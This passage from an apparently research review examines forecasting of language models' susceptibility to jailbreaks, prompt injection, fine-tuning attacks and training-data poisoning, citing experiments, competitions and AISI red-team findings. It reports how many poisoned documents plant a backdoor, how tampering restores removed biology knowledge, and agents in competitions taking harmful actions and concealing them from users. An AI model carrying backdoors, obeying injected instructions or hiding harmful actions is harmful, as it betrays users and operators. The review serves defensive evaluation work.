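The main results from Helm and colleagues rely on a judge that counts an answer as a success if it has at least ten characters and contains none of 30 stock refusal phrases. The average attack success rate (ASR) was 51% under this judge, but 23% when a language model judged a sample of the answers. Nguyen and colleagues found a much wider gap for attacks written in languages with little training data, where the average ASR was 96.0% with a keyword judge and 2.7% with a stricter one. In the experiment by Helm and colleagues, the two judges largely agreed on which models were more susceptible (a correlation of 0.86), and the forecasts identified those models about equally well under either judge, so the rankings are more trustworthy than the rates.

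The random splits probably made prediction easier than it would be in practice. The collection includes three versions of GPT-4o and several sizes of Gemma 3, so the models with known rates often included some closely related to a model in the test group. A developer with a new generation of models may have nothing so similar to compare it with. A harder test would use only models released before a certain date to predict the rates of those released afterwards.

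The method also predicts the success of a fixed list of prompts, each tried once, so attacks that search for better prompts would need a separate forecast.

### From plain requests to disguised ones

The simplest way to predict one attack's result from another's is to start with undisguised harmful requests. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, gave 12 models the same 400 harmful requests, first plainly and then inside published jailbreak templates. Depending on the model, 1.8% to 16.8% of the plain requests succeeded, as did 9.4% to 70.8% of the disguised ones. The models ranked almost identically on the two tests, with a rank correlation of 0.96.

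The size of the increase was also fairly regular when measured in odds, the ratio of successes to failures. The templates multiplied the odds of success by 5.7 to 18.1. For a model that answers 2% of plain requests, this gives a forecast of 10% to 27% for disguised ones. That range is wide, and the 2% itself may be unreliable. If the judge wrongly counted 1.8% of refusals as successes, the most robust models in Pal's test might not have answered any plain requests.

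### Tampering with a model to predict its response to prompts

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) examines whether tampering with a language model can help predict how it would respond to prompts that nobody has tried. In model tampering, the tester changes the model's weights or internal activity as well as its inputs, which puts the model under more stress than it would face in use.

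They used eight methods to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from Llama 3 8B Instruct. They saved eight versions from each method at different stages of training and added one public model, making 65 in total. They ran five input attacks and six tampering attacks on each model and measured how much each attack raised its score on a multiple-choice biology test.

The results form a table with 65 rows and 11 columns. Describing a model's robustness would take 11 numbers if every attack exploited a different weakness, but only one if they all exploited the same weakness. Che and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds a few combinations of the columns that capture most of the differences between the rows. Three combinations captured 89% of the variation, so a model's results against a few well-chosen attacks help predict its results against the rest.

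Some of this regularity comes from the design of the experiment. Many of the 65 models are successive stages of the same training run, and the results of the five input attacks were strongly correlated with one another (0.78 to 0.97). A new kind of attack might not fit the pattern.

The most useful tampering attacks for comparing models were the milder ones, such as pruning (removing the least important weights) and fine-tuning (brief further training) on ordinary Wikipedia text. Models that regained more knowledge under these attacks also tended to regain more under the input attacks.

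Fine-tuning on biology papers was much more powerful. Che and colleagues did this in two ways, one changing all the weights and the other training a small add-on. The more successful of the two matched or beat the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. It also matched or beat a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, on 60 of the 65. Only the researchers affiliated with the institute had access to that attack.

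Fine-tuning gives a cautious estimate because it can change whatever is suppressing the knowledge, while a prompt leaves the weights unchanged. The estimate doesn't guarantee an upper limit, since the private attack beat it on five models, and it can also be much too high. The table gives the biology test scores for the best version from each method, where guessing would score about 25%.

| Method of removing knowledge | Before attack | After the best input attack | After the best tampering attack |
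|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% |

For seven of the eight methods, tampering raised the score to between 57% and 71%, but no input attack raised it above 39%. Representation rerouting and ELM look about equally weak when judged by tampering alone, but input attacks recovered two points with representation rerouting and 14 with ELM. TAR resisted tampering best, but its models had difficulty producing fluent text even before the attacks.

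The last column measures a real threat if a model's weights are public, because anyone can download and fine-tune the model. If outsiders can only query the model, the column is a stress test that the developer has to interpret.

Combining input and tampering attacks gave somewhat better predictions. Che and colleagues predicted the success of the best input attack on models from one method, using results from the other methods. With four attacks as predictors, including tampering attacks raised prediction accuracy from 0.77 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect, but it did not consistently improve predictions of input attacks' average success. Most tampering results were also only weakly related to scores on a different biology test from the institute, so they may not carry over to other kinds of knowledge.

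### Jailbreaks and the limits of one base model

Che and colleagues repeated the experiment with jailbreaks on nine versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with everything. Fine-tuning again beat the best input attack on the eight models trained to refuse. However, the models most vulnerable to tampering were not reliably the ones most vulnerable to input attacks.

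Nine models are too few to settle whether the two are related. In a sample that small, a correlation must reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so a moderate relationship could easily be missed. Tampering results did correlate with the success of Cascade, a private attack from the company Haize Labs that takes several turns of conversation. But tampering was not generally more successful than Cascade, so it would not have given a cautious estimate of what Cascade could achieve.

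Every model in both experiments derives from Llama 3 8B Instruct. A larger model, or one with a different design, might suppress knowledge or refuse requests by other means, and fine-tuning attacks might then be less useful for predicting how well prompt attacks work. A developer could check this by running both kinds of attack on several versions of its own model.

The input attacks were also weaker than they could have been, because each had to add the same text to every question. An attacker who tailored the text to each question might beat the fine-tuning estimate more often.

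### Whether larger models are harder to attack

A model's size would be a convenient predictor because developers know it before training starts. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested size as a predictor on text classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, built from the Pythia family of open language models. The attacks added a string of text to each input.

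For models not trained against attacks, the effect of size depended on the task. In film review classification, the ASR fell from almost 100% on the smallest model to less than 20% on the largest. In spam detection, the ASR was higher on a model with 6.7 billion parameters than on one with 124 million. Size made no apparent difference when models judged which of two words was longer.

Size helped more when the models had adversarial training, in which a developer repeatedly attacks a model and trains it on the attacked examples. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, although each round took more computation. This may explain why, in the same study, the robustness of chat models with safety training increased steadily with size.

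In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reanalysed the Pythia data and estimated how much adversarial training compute is needed to bring the attack success rate below 10%. The amount grows as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters, so a model ten times larger would need about four times as much (95% interval: 2.6 to 6 times). Pretraining compute grows faster with model size, so adversarial training would take up a shrinking share of the total.

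Attackers can use more computation too. At every model size Howe and colleagues studied, the attack success rate rose when attackers and defenders both doubled their computation. The attackers' advantage was smaller against larger models, and defenders might eventually gain the advantage if that trend continued, but nobody has shown that it will.

Howe and colleagues also tested whether adversarial training protects against unfamiliar attacks. Training against a strong attack protected models of every size against a weaker one. The training attacks always added a string to the end of the text. When the attacker inserted the string 90% of the way through instead, larger models kept most of their protection and smaller ones kept less. When the attacker put it at the beginning, no model reliably resisted the attack. A developer who tested only strings at the end would have badly underestimated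 this weakness.

Pal found that larger chat models were less susceptible to jailbreak templates within two families. The attack success rate was 70.8% for Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, 51.2% with 7 billion and 12.6% with 72 billion. For Llama, it was 65.6% with 1 billion, 53.8% with 3 billion and 17.4% with 70 billion. The pattern was less consistent across families. Phi-3.5-mini has 3.8 billion parameters and a rate of 25.4%, while Mixtral has 47 billion and a rate of 41.0%. Pal ran the small models in compressed form on a single machine and accessed the large ones through online services, which could account for some of the apparent effect of size.

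Other results on model size are mixed. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared three reward models, which score other models' answers during training, and found that the middle-sized one was generally the hardest to attack. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) tested how well 21 language models could learn from examples in an altered prompt. Robustness tended to rise with capacity, but only among models that could do the task in the first place. Canale cites one study in which jailbreaks that fill the prompt with bad examples needed fewer examples on larger models, and another that found no effect of size within families from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Canale also cites evidence that larger models are more susceptible to data poisoning, which the next section discusses.

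### The gap between attacker and target

An attacker's ability may matter as much as the target's. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairings in which one language model tried to jailbreak another. The attackers were open models whose safety training the researchers had removed, and the 29 targets included closed models from several companies. For each of 50 harmful requests, the attacker had up to 25 attempts with each of several methods that imitate human persuasion. The researchers kept the result of the most successful method for each pair.

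They measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and converted each score x to logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)). The capability gap, δ, is the attacker's converted score minus the target's. For a typical target, the relationship was

logit(ASR) = 1.73 × δ − 0.79.

| Attacker's exam score | Target's exam score | Predicted ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 83% |
| 50% | 50% | 31% |
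| 80% | 80% | 31% |
| 50% | 80% | 4% |

If the formula is right, a model becomes easier to jailbreak after release as better attackers become available, even though the model stays the same. The ASR against a target with a score of 50% would rise from 31% to 83% as the attacker's score rose from 50% to 80%. A forecast of susceptibility therefore needs an expiry date, or at least needs retesting whenever someone releases a much stronger open model.

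The evidence for the formula is fairly good among the models tested. A curve fitted only to Qwen2.5 models closely matched the results for closed reasoning models from Google and OpenAI. In a separate analysis, the target's exam score alone explained 83% of the variation in the highest ASR that any attacker achieved against it. But that figure excludes four early Llama models that were far more robust than their scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that unusually heavy safety training was the reason. A new model with similar training could also be far more robust than its exam score predicts.

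An exam score is also a rough measure of attacking ability. Training a weak model to write jailbreaks might make it a much stronger attacker without improving its score, and better attack methods shift the whole curve. Panfilov and colleagues treat a human as an attacker with a score of 89.8% and predict that human attackers will become less effective as models overtake them. Such a person would succeed on about 11% of requests against a model that scores 95%, according to the formula. However, people can reuse a trick from one request on the next, which the attacking models in this experiment did not do.

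The exam is becoming less useful. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that leading models already score above 90% on exams of this kind. Small differences affect the forecast more near the top of the scale, where going from 90% to 95% changes the converted score as much as going from 50% to 68%. A few badly written exam questions could therefore noticeably change the predicted ASR.

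Capability is a much weaker predictor of susceptibility to prompt injection. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in the files and program output that 19 models read while carrying out computing tasks. The correlation between exam score and attack success rate (ASR) was −0.28, so capability accounted for only about 8% of the variation between models. Models that took more steps to complete their tasks without an attack tended to be more susceptible (a correlation of about 0.50), but this relationship did not hold across runs of a single model. Dziemian and colleagues also found only a weak relationship between capability and robustness in a public competition with 13 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the more capable models, had the highest ASR, at 8.5%.

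The difference may come from what attackers request in each type of attack. In a jailbreak, the request is usually harmful, and a more capable model may be better at recognising a disguised harmful request. An injected instruction can be for something ordinary. In one of the competition's scenarios, a marketing email contained an instruction for an assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read. The assistant might properly do that if its user asked, so to resist the attack it has to identify who gave the instruction.

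## Experiments on predicting harm from poisoned training data

Poisoned data harms a model during training, so a forecast must be based on the training plan or on a model trained on clean data. Where no certificate applies, researchers train models on deliberately poisoned data and check whether anything measurable beforehand would have predicted the result.

### Which images are easiest to poison

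Targeted poisoning aims to change a model's answer on a single input. For example, an attacker might want a classifier to label one photograph of a plane as a bird but classify all other images normally. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which photographs would be easiest to attack, using only information from clean models. The attacker in their experiments knows the clean data and the training method, and can usually make slight changes to 1% of the training images without changing their labels. An attack succeeds only if the retrained classifier gives the wrong answer the attacker chose.

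In one experiment, researchers attacked each of 100 CIFAR-10 photographs of planes nine times, once for every wrong class, and retrained the classifier eight times per attack. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the 900 attacks worked in all eight retrainings and 17% worked in fewer than 40% of them. An average over random targets is therefore a poor forecast for most individual targets. An attacker who can choose among many photographs should almost certainly succeed, while one who needs a particular photograph may well fail.

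Their first signal comes from clean training dynamics, the changes in a model's predictions as it trains on clean data. Xu and colleagues trained a classifier from 100 random starting points, with 40 passes through the data each time, and recorded its prediction for every test photograph after each pass. A photograph's ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA) is the share of its 4,000 predictions that are correct. If the predictions for a photograph keep changing during clean training, a little poison should be enough to change the classifier's prediction. A variant, the dominant prediction score, is the share of predictions that went to the most common class, so it doesn't require the correct label.

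The table compares attacks on photographs with high and low EPA.

| Test | Success rate, high EPA | Success rate, low EPA |
|---|---|---|
| Planes, whole network trained | 47% | 94% |
| Only the last layer trained, first attack | 1% | 28% |
| Only the last layer trained, second attack | 50% | 95% |
| Dogs, 1% of training images altered | 96% | 99% |
| Dogs, 0.1% of training images altered | 26% | 66% |
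| TinyImageNet, one pair of classes | 66% | 25% |

The first row may exaggerate how well EPA predicts harm, because the low group includes photographs that clean models already get wrong. One photograph of a car had an EPA of only 0.03. If a clean classifier already gives the answer the attacker wants, the attack counts as a success even if the poison has no effect. The second and third rows are better evidence, since Xu and colleagues used only photographs that every clean model classified correctly by the end of training, and the gap was still large.

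EPA can also help predict whether an attack will succeed when a classifier's final confidence does not. In one test, Xu and colleagues compared two groups of plane images that clean models classified with more than 99.8% confidence on average. Attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the group with an average EPA of 0.996 and 91% of the time on the group with an average EPA of 0.925.

Attacks needed much more poison to succeed about as often on photographs with high EPA. With 5% of the training data poisoned, attacks on the ten photographs with the highest EPA succeeded 73% of the time. Attacks on the ten with the lowest EPA succeeded 70% of the time with only 0.1% poisoned.

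These comparisons all use the extremes of the ranking. Among 200 randomly chosen plane photographs, the correlation between EPA and attack success was −0.14 for the study's main attack and −0.51 for another, so EPA accounted for about 2% and 26% of the variation. EPA is useful for finding the photographs most in need of protection but is a weak predictor for a typical one. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the order reversed. Xu and colleagues suspect that 500 training images per class were too few for the classifier to learn steadily, which would make its fluctuations uninformative.

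### Which wrong answer is easiest to cause

EPA gives each photograph one score regardless of which class the attacker wants the model to predict, although it may be much easier to make a model mistake a plane for a bird than for a frog. Two other signals take the attacker's chosen class into account.

The poisoning distance, δ, measures how far a clean model's weights must move before the model gives a particular wrong answer. Xu and colleagues calculate which direction of weight change makes that answer more likely fastest, then search for the smallest single step in that direction that changes the model's decision to that answer. If a step of 0.10 produces "bird" and a step of 0.14 produces "frog", "bird" should be the easier target. The calculation requires only the model's weights and takes 1.3 seconds for all nine wrong classes.

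The poison budget, τ, is an estimate of how much poisoned data it would take to reach those altered weights. Training settles where all the examples' pulls on the weights cancel out. At the altered weights, the clean examples would pull the model back towards its old answer, so the poisoned examples would have to balance that pull. A theorem from earlier work gives the smallest share of poisoned data that could do so.

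The theorem concerns one particular set of altered weights, and an attacker could cause the same wrong answer by reaching a different set, so τ is not a certificate. The average values of τ were also all below 0.4%, so they would not have ruled out attacks with a 1% budget anyway.

For each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, Xu and colleagues compared the hardest wrong answer to cause with the easiest. Each of the two signals ranked the two correctly for eight classes. The differences were small compared with the variation between photographs, so a forecast for a single photograph would often be wrong. For planes, the average distance was 0.119 for the hardest wrong answer and 0.105 for the easiest, with standard deviations of 0.042 and 0.030.

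### A nearly constant number of documents

Xu and colleagues left out backdoors because a backdoor's success depends largely on its trigger. Most poisoning research on language models concerns backdoors, and its forecasts are about how much poisoned data a model can train on before it learns one. Researchers used to express this amount as a percentage of the training data.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's data. To separate the effect of the amount of data from that of model size, they also trained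 the two smaller models on half and double that amount of text. They ran each combination three times, training 72 models in total.

The backdoor made a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Souly and colleagues measured its effect by the rise in perplexity, which is high when a text's tokens are hard to predict. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was visibly damaged. The backdoor did not work reliably at any model size with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every size, even though the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

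The table shows the forecasts a developer would have made for larger amounts of data after testing only the smallest model, finding that 250 poisoned documents were enough, and assuming that success depended on the percentage of poisoned documents.

| Clean training data | Documents needed if the percentage matters | Documents needed if the number matters | Share of the data that 250 documents make up |
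|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (smallest model) | 250 | 250 | 0.0035% |
| 120 billion tokens | 2,500 | 250 | 0.00035% |
| 260 billion tokens (largest model) | 5,400 | 250 | 0.00016% |

When the clean data grow tenfold, the percentage-based estimate is ten times too high. This error matters most for a developer who sets a safety limit as a percentage of the data. A limit of 0.001% would allow about 70 of these documents in 12 billion tokens, fewer than the 100 that failed, but about 700 in 120 billion tokens.

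The experiment tried only three numbers of documents, so it can show only that the threshold is nearly constant across model sizes. The threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 250 at each size, so it could vary by a factor of up to 2.5, which is still far less than the percentage theory predicts. The backdoor was also somewhat weaker on the smallest model with 250 documents, but not with 500.

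In its account of the study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. It also points out that attackers' main difficulty is getting their material into the training data, which a count of documents doesn't measure.

### Forecasts from a training plan

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests. They fitted a formula to the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct,

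ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β),

where n is the number of training examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. According to this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples out of 1,000 and about 34 out of 100,000.

This is close to what a developer would want, a forecast that needs only the training plan. However, a program found the formula by searching through many candidates, and Souly and colleagues warn that slightly different data could have led to another. They fitted separate formulas for two other models, so none of the three has predicted the results for a new model.

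The developer's settings can matter more than the amount of clean data. A backdoor that switched GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to German needed 90 poisoned examples to reach 80% success, but only 20 when the learning rate was sixteen times higher. The learning rate controls how strongly each example changes the weights. Later training on about 100 examples that directly contradicted the backdoor cut its success rate to below 30%, although a developer would have to know about the backdoor to write them.

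In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that diluting poisoned data with clean data can strengthen the poison's effect.

### Where the threshold changes

The number of poisoned examples needed to implant a backdoor depends heavily on the behaviour it triggers. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of about 50 for a backdoor that makes fine-tuned models more compliant, across models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and training sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. *SilentCall* (2026), which studies hidden misuse of software tools, reports 161 training runs on Qwen3-4B. The model learned no backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when 750 made up 49% of the data, and success became common only with about 1,000 or more.

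Both results support counting poisoned examples instead of measuring their percentage of the training data. But the thresholds differ by a factor of at least 15, so a developer cannot apply the gibberish experiment's threshold of 250 examples to another behaviour. Even the right threshold may not predict the result when the number of poisoned examples is close to it. In the *SilentCall* runs, the outcome near the threshold depended on the random seed and could not be predicted from the training loss, which developers normally watch.

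*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied a harder behaviour that had to survive later training. The success rate rose with model size, but 2,500 poisoned documents produced a rate of only 1.4% in a single run of the largest model.

Evidence on whether model size predicts susceptibility is mixed. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that a backdoor became reliable with 15 poisoned examples on a model with 7 billion parameters and 23 on one with 1.5 billion, but it compared only two models from one family, with a few runs of each. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of fine-tuning attack and found that success depended strongly on the model and did not rise steadily with size. In earlier work, one backdoor had carried over between languages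 almost perfectly on larger models, but it failed completely on the models of 1 to 4 billion parameters in this study.

In all of these experiments, the researchers looked for a pattern only after poisoning the models, and none of them used the pattern to predict the outcome for a held-out model.

The percentage of training data that is poisoned may still be the right measure for other kinds of harm. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) models how a language model's general quality declines as that percentage grows.

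A small experiment by Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, shows how hard it can be to test a predictor. They fine-tuned two models to sort security alerts, using poisoned data to teach them to dismiss every alert about a user called Alice. When trained on clean data instead, Llama 3.1 8B dismissed 20% of the malicious alerts about Alice and Qwen3 4B dismissed 71%. They suggest that a model with a high error rate may be an easier target, which resembles the reasoning behind EPA. But after poisoning, both models dismissed 100% of them, so the experiment could not show which was more susceptible. A smaller dose of poison might have revealed a difference.

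The usual measures of poisoning describe an attack and are not designed to predict how susceptible a clean model is. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) defines six such measures, including success rate, efficiency and persistence.

### Hostile fine-tuning of a finished model

An attacker who can fine-tune a finished model may need only a few harmful examples to undo its safety training. A developer can measure this susceptibility by fine-tuning the model on such examples, as Che and colleagues did, but a score calculated before any fine-tuning would take less compute and would not depend on one set of harmful examples.

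In *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024), Peng, Chen and colleagues proposed such a score, called VISAGE. They changed the weights of four open chat models in random directions and found that each model kept refusing harmful requests until the change reached a certain size, when its refusals collapsed. They call the safe region around the original weights a safety basin.

The VISAGE score is meant to predict how safe a model will stay after fine-tuning, with a higher score indicating a safer model. To compute it, researchers move the model's weights step by step along a random direction, by up to half the weights' own size. At each step they give the model 80 harmful requests and record the attack success rate. The score is 100 minus the average of these rates, leaving out any step at which every request succeeded, and is averaged over three directions.

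They then fine-tuned two of the four models on harmful examples. The table gives the share of 520 harmful requests that succeeded.

| Model | VISAGE score | Before fine-tuning | After 10 harmful examples | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 85.3 | 0.2% | 85.2% | 90.2% | 95.4% |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | 73.3 | 2.5% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 96.7% |

The model with the higher score stayed slightly safer, but this is very weak evidence. Even a meaningless score has an even chance of putting two models in the right order, and the success rates before fine-tuning already gave the same order. Llama 3 8B Instruct would have made a better test, because it had a higher VISAGE score than Llama 2 but also a slightly higher success rate before fine-tuning. Peng and colleagues scored it but did not fine-tune it. Both models they fine-tuned were among the four in which they had found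 the safety basin, so they did not test VISAGE on any model outside that group.

The score also may not measure the right thing. Peng and colleagues note that a random direction is almost at right angles to the path that fine-tuning takes, so a model could withstand random changes and still quickly become unsafe when fine-tuned on harmful examples. Because the score leaves out the steps at which every request succeeded, it mostly reflects the depth of the basin. The basin's width, which they suggest measuring in future work, seems more relevant to how much fine-tuning a model can withstand. The score also depends on the system prompt, and removing the prompt lowered one Mistral model's score from 74 to 21.

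The training data affected the success rate far more than the choice of model did. When Peng and colleagues added 100 safe examples to the 100 harmful ones, the success rate stayed at about 1% or less for both models. This protects a developer who controls the fine-tuning, for example by offering it as a service, but an attacker who has the weights can leave the safe examples out.

Other work examines the fine-tuning data or the training process instead of the finished model. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) proposes scoring individual training examples by how much they weaken a model's safety, which could help a developer screen a customer's data. *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (2026) records how likely a model is to refuse a set of harmful requests at release, then tracks that likelihood during fine-tuning. A drop can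 warn the developer to intervene, but only after training has begun.

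## Tests in which attackers adapt to the model

Many of the forecasts described so far depend on attacks chosen in advance. A real attacker can study the model, notice which attempts fail and change approach. The most demanding tests let the testers' attacks adapt in the same way.

### Why a fixed set of attacks gives a floor

Suppose a developer tries 200 saved jailbreaks on an AI homework tutor, and six of them get it to write an essay. Anyone with the same access could use those six, and the best attacker may do much better with tricks the developer never tried. A fixed set of attacks therefore gives a lower bound on the model's susceptibility to the strongest attacker the threat model allows, provided the judge counted the successes correctly. The bound doesn't apply to ordinary attackers, who may never find any of the six.

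The measured success rate can also fall without the model becoming much safer. If the developer trains the tutor to refuse all 200 saved prompts, the rate drops to zero, but a pupil with a new trick may have as good a chance as before. A larger collection doesn't help much if its prompts resemble one another. Xu and colleagues point out in their survey of jailbreaks that many methods reuse fixed patterns, which makes the prompts easier to detect. Several well-known methods produce fewer than ten variants for a given goal, so a filter that recognises a few patterns might block thousands of prompts.

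Like a test with fixed attacks, an adaptive test gives only a lower bound on a model's susceptibility, because a better attacker might succeed more often. But the adaptive test's bound is often much higher, as the searching attacker's results on Claude Fable 5 showed.

### How stronger attacks changed earlier results

In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested nine image-classifier defences that a leading conference had accepted that year. Seven of them made the classifiers' gradients useless for finding attacks. This masking, which can also mislead CLEVER, made the defences look stronger than they were. Athalye and colleagues designed attacks to work around it and defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other one partly.

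Designing those attacks took expert work. In 2020, Croce and Hein released AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that testers don't need to adjust. They ran it on more than 50 published models and, for all but one, measured a lower accuracy under attack than the original paper had reported. AutoAttack made weak evaluations much easier to spot. However, it doesn't adapt to unusual defences, so a good result against it doesn't guarantee that a model will withstand other attacks.

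Something similar later happened with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Their attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the defences, although the original evaluations had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

Language models have no equivalent of AutoAttack. Programs that use little compute find adversarial images far better than people can, but Nasr and colleagues observe that experts still find attacks on language models that automated methods miss. This is one reason some of the largest tests have been competitions with cash prizes.

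### Attack competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in March and April 2025. Participants attacked AI agents, which are models that can use tools, in 44 simulated workplaces. In one scenario, the agent was a medical clerk, and the attacker had to make it reveal another patient's records. Participants didn't know which company's model they were attacking, but they saw its responses immediately and could revise their attacks. A program judged each submission, and participants could appeal to human experts. Participants got all 22 models to violate rules, and repeatedly caused every type of violation the organisers had set as a target.

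Dziemian and colleagues describe a follow-up competition that concerned only prompt injection. The table compares the two.

| | March–April 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | about 272,000 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | 3.4% | 3.2% |

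The first competition's published average success rate of 12.7% counts successes per session, and one session could contain many attempts. Most of the apparent improvement in security between that figure and the second competition's 3.2% comes from the change of unit. Even the last row is only a rough comparison, because the models and the rules differed. In the first competition, attacks hidden in material the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

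The second competition also had a stricter definition of success. In most scenarios, the agent had to carry out the harmful action and then give the user a final reply that showed no sign of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts, roughly twice its published attack success rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 did so about four times as often as its published rate of 0.5%, because only about 24% of its harmful actions also met the other criteria. An operator worried about deleted files would want the higher figures, which count harmful actions whether or not the agent hides them.

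Attackers can also achieve many of their goals even when only a small share of their attempts succeeds. Participants achieved 13 of 37 harmful goals at least once on Opus 4.5 and all 37 on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Dziemian and colleagues found that successful attacks on each model grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. For several models, successes began to grow faster between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because someone had found an effective attack and reused it. One participant contributed every version of a template that, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A forecast based on the first few thousand attempts could easily miss a discovery like that. OpenAI's o3 joined the first competition late, after participants had practised on other models, and the organisers warn that this may have inflated the success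 rate of attacks on it.

The results therefore depend on who takes part. Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. Real attackers seldom know that much. But the bound doesn't account for skill, and a more skilled participant with the same information could have succeeded more often.

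Neither competition gives much support for predicting robustness from capability. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models' scores on GPQA, a difficult science exam, with the success rates of attacks from the first competition, and finds that capability explains about 10% of the variation between models. The relationship in the second competition was about as weak (a correlation of −0.31) and could easily be due to chance. Within the Claude 4.5 family, the success rate did fall as capability rose, from 1.3% for Haiku to 1.0% for Sonnet and 0.5% for Opus. Dziemian and colleagues think the developer's training methods matter more than capability.

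### Expert time as a measure

A success rate is of little use for comparing systems when attackers eventually succeed against all of them. For every system it has tested, AISI has found a universal jailbreak, which is an attack that works across a range of harmful requests.

AISI tested two systems released six months apart on requests related to biological misuse. On the first, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours of expert work and required a new jailbreak. Once found, both attacks worked about equally well, so comparing success rates would not have shown that the effort required had increased about 40 times.

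The effort an attack takes also gives some indication of who could carry it out. If an expert's time costs $200 an hour, the first jailbreak cost about $33 and the second at least $1,400. The higher price might deter someone who wants to amuse friends, but not a well-funded criminal group. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than an expert to develop an attack like the second. Nasr and colleagues instead assumed an attacker with ample computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. Their approach suits testing a claim that a defence is secure, while measuring expert time is more useful for deciding whether an imperfect defence is worth having.

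Time is a noisy measure, though, because discovery depends partly on luck. If two systems were equally hard to break and an expert had the same chance of success in every minute of work, one search would still take more than 40 times as long as the other in about 5% of such comparisons. AISI compared only two tests, so the size of the improvement is uncertain even if the improvement is real.

Several experts give a better estimate, provided the testers also count the hours of those who fail. For example, five experts might each work for up to 20 hours, with three succeeding after 3, 8 and 15 hours and two giving up at the limit. Their total would be 66 hours for three successes, or 22 hours per success. If the chance of success per hour is constant, this is a better estimate than 8.7 hours, the average of the three successful times.

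A measurement of how long experts take to break a model can also go out of date as soon as someone publishes an attack. The ten-minute attack was quick because someone else had already found and published the weakness. If whoever found the seven-hour jailbreak published it, the next attacker might need only minutes, at least until the developer fixed the problem. The developer of an open model can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

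A time measured for one kind of request may not apply to another. AISI found that the same system could be much harder to jailbreak for biological misuse than for other topics, partly because companies add monitoring aimed at particular dangers. Even within one topic, some systems answered certain harmful requests without a jailbreak.

### Reporting many configurations of an attack

Most attacks have settings, such as how often the attacker may rewrite a prompt. Researchers often publish the success rate for only the best configuration, or combination of settings. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) proposes reporting two further measures.

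The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) is

VSM = (best ASR − average ASR) / best ASR,

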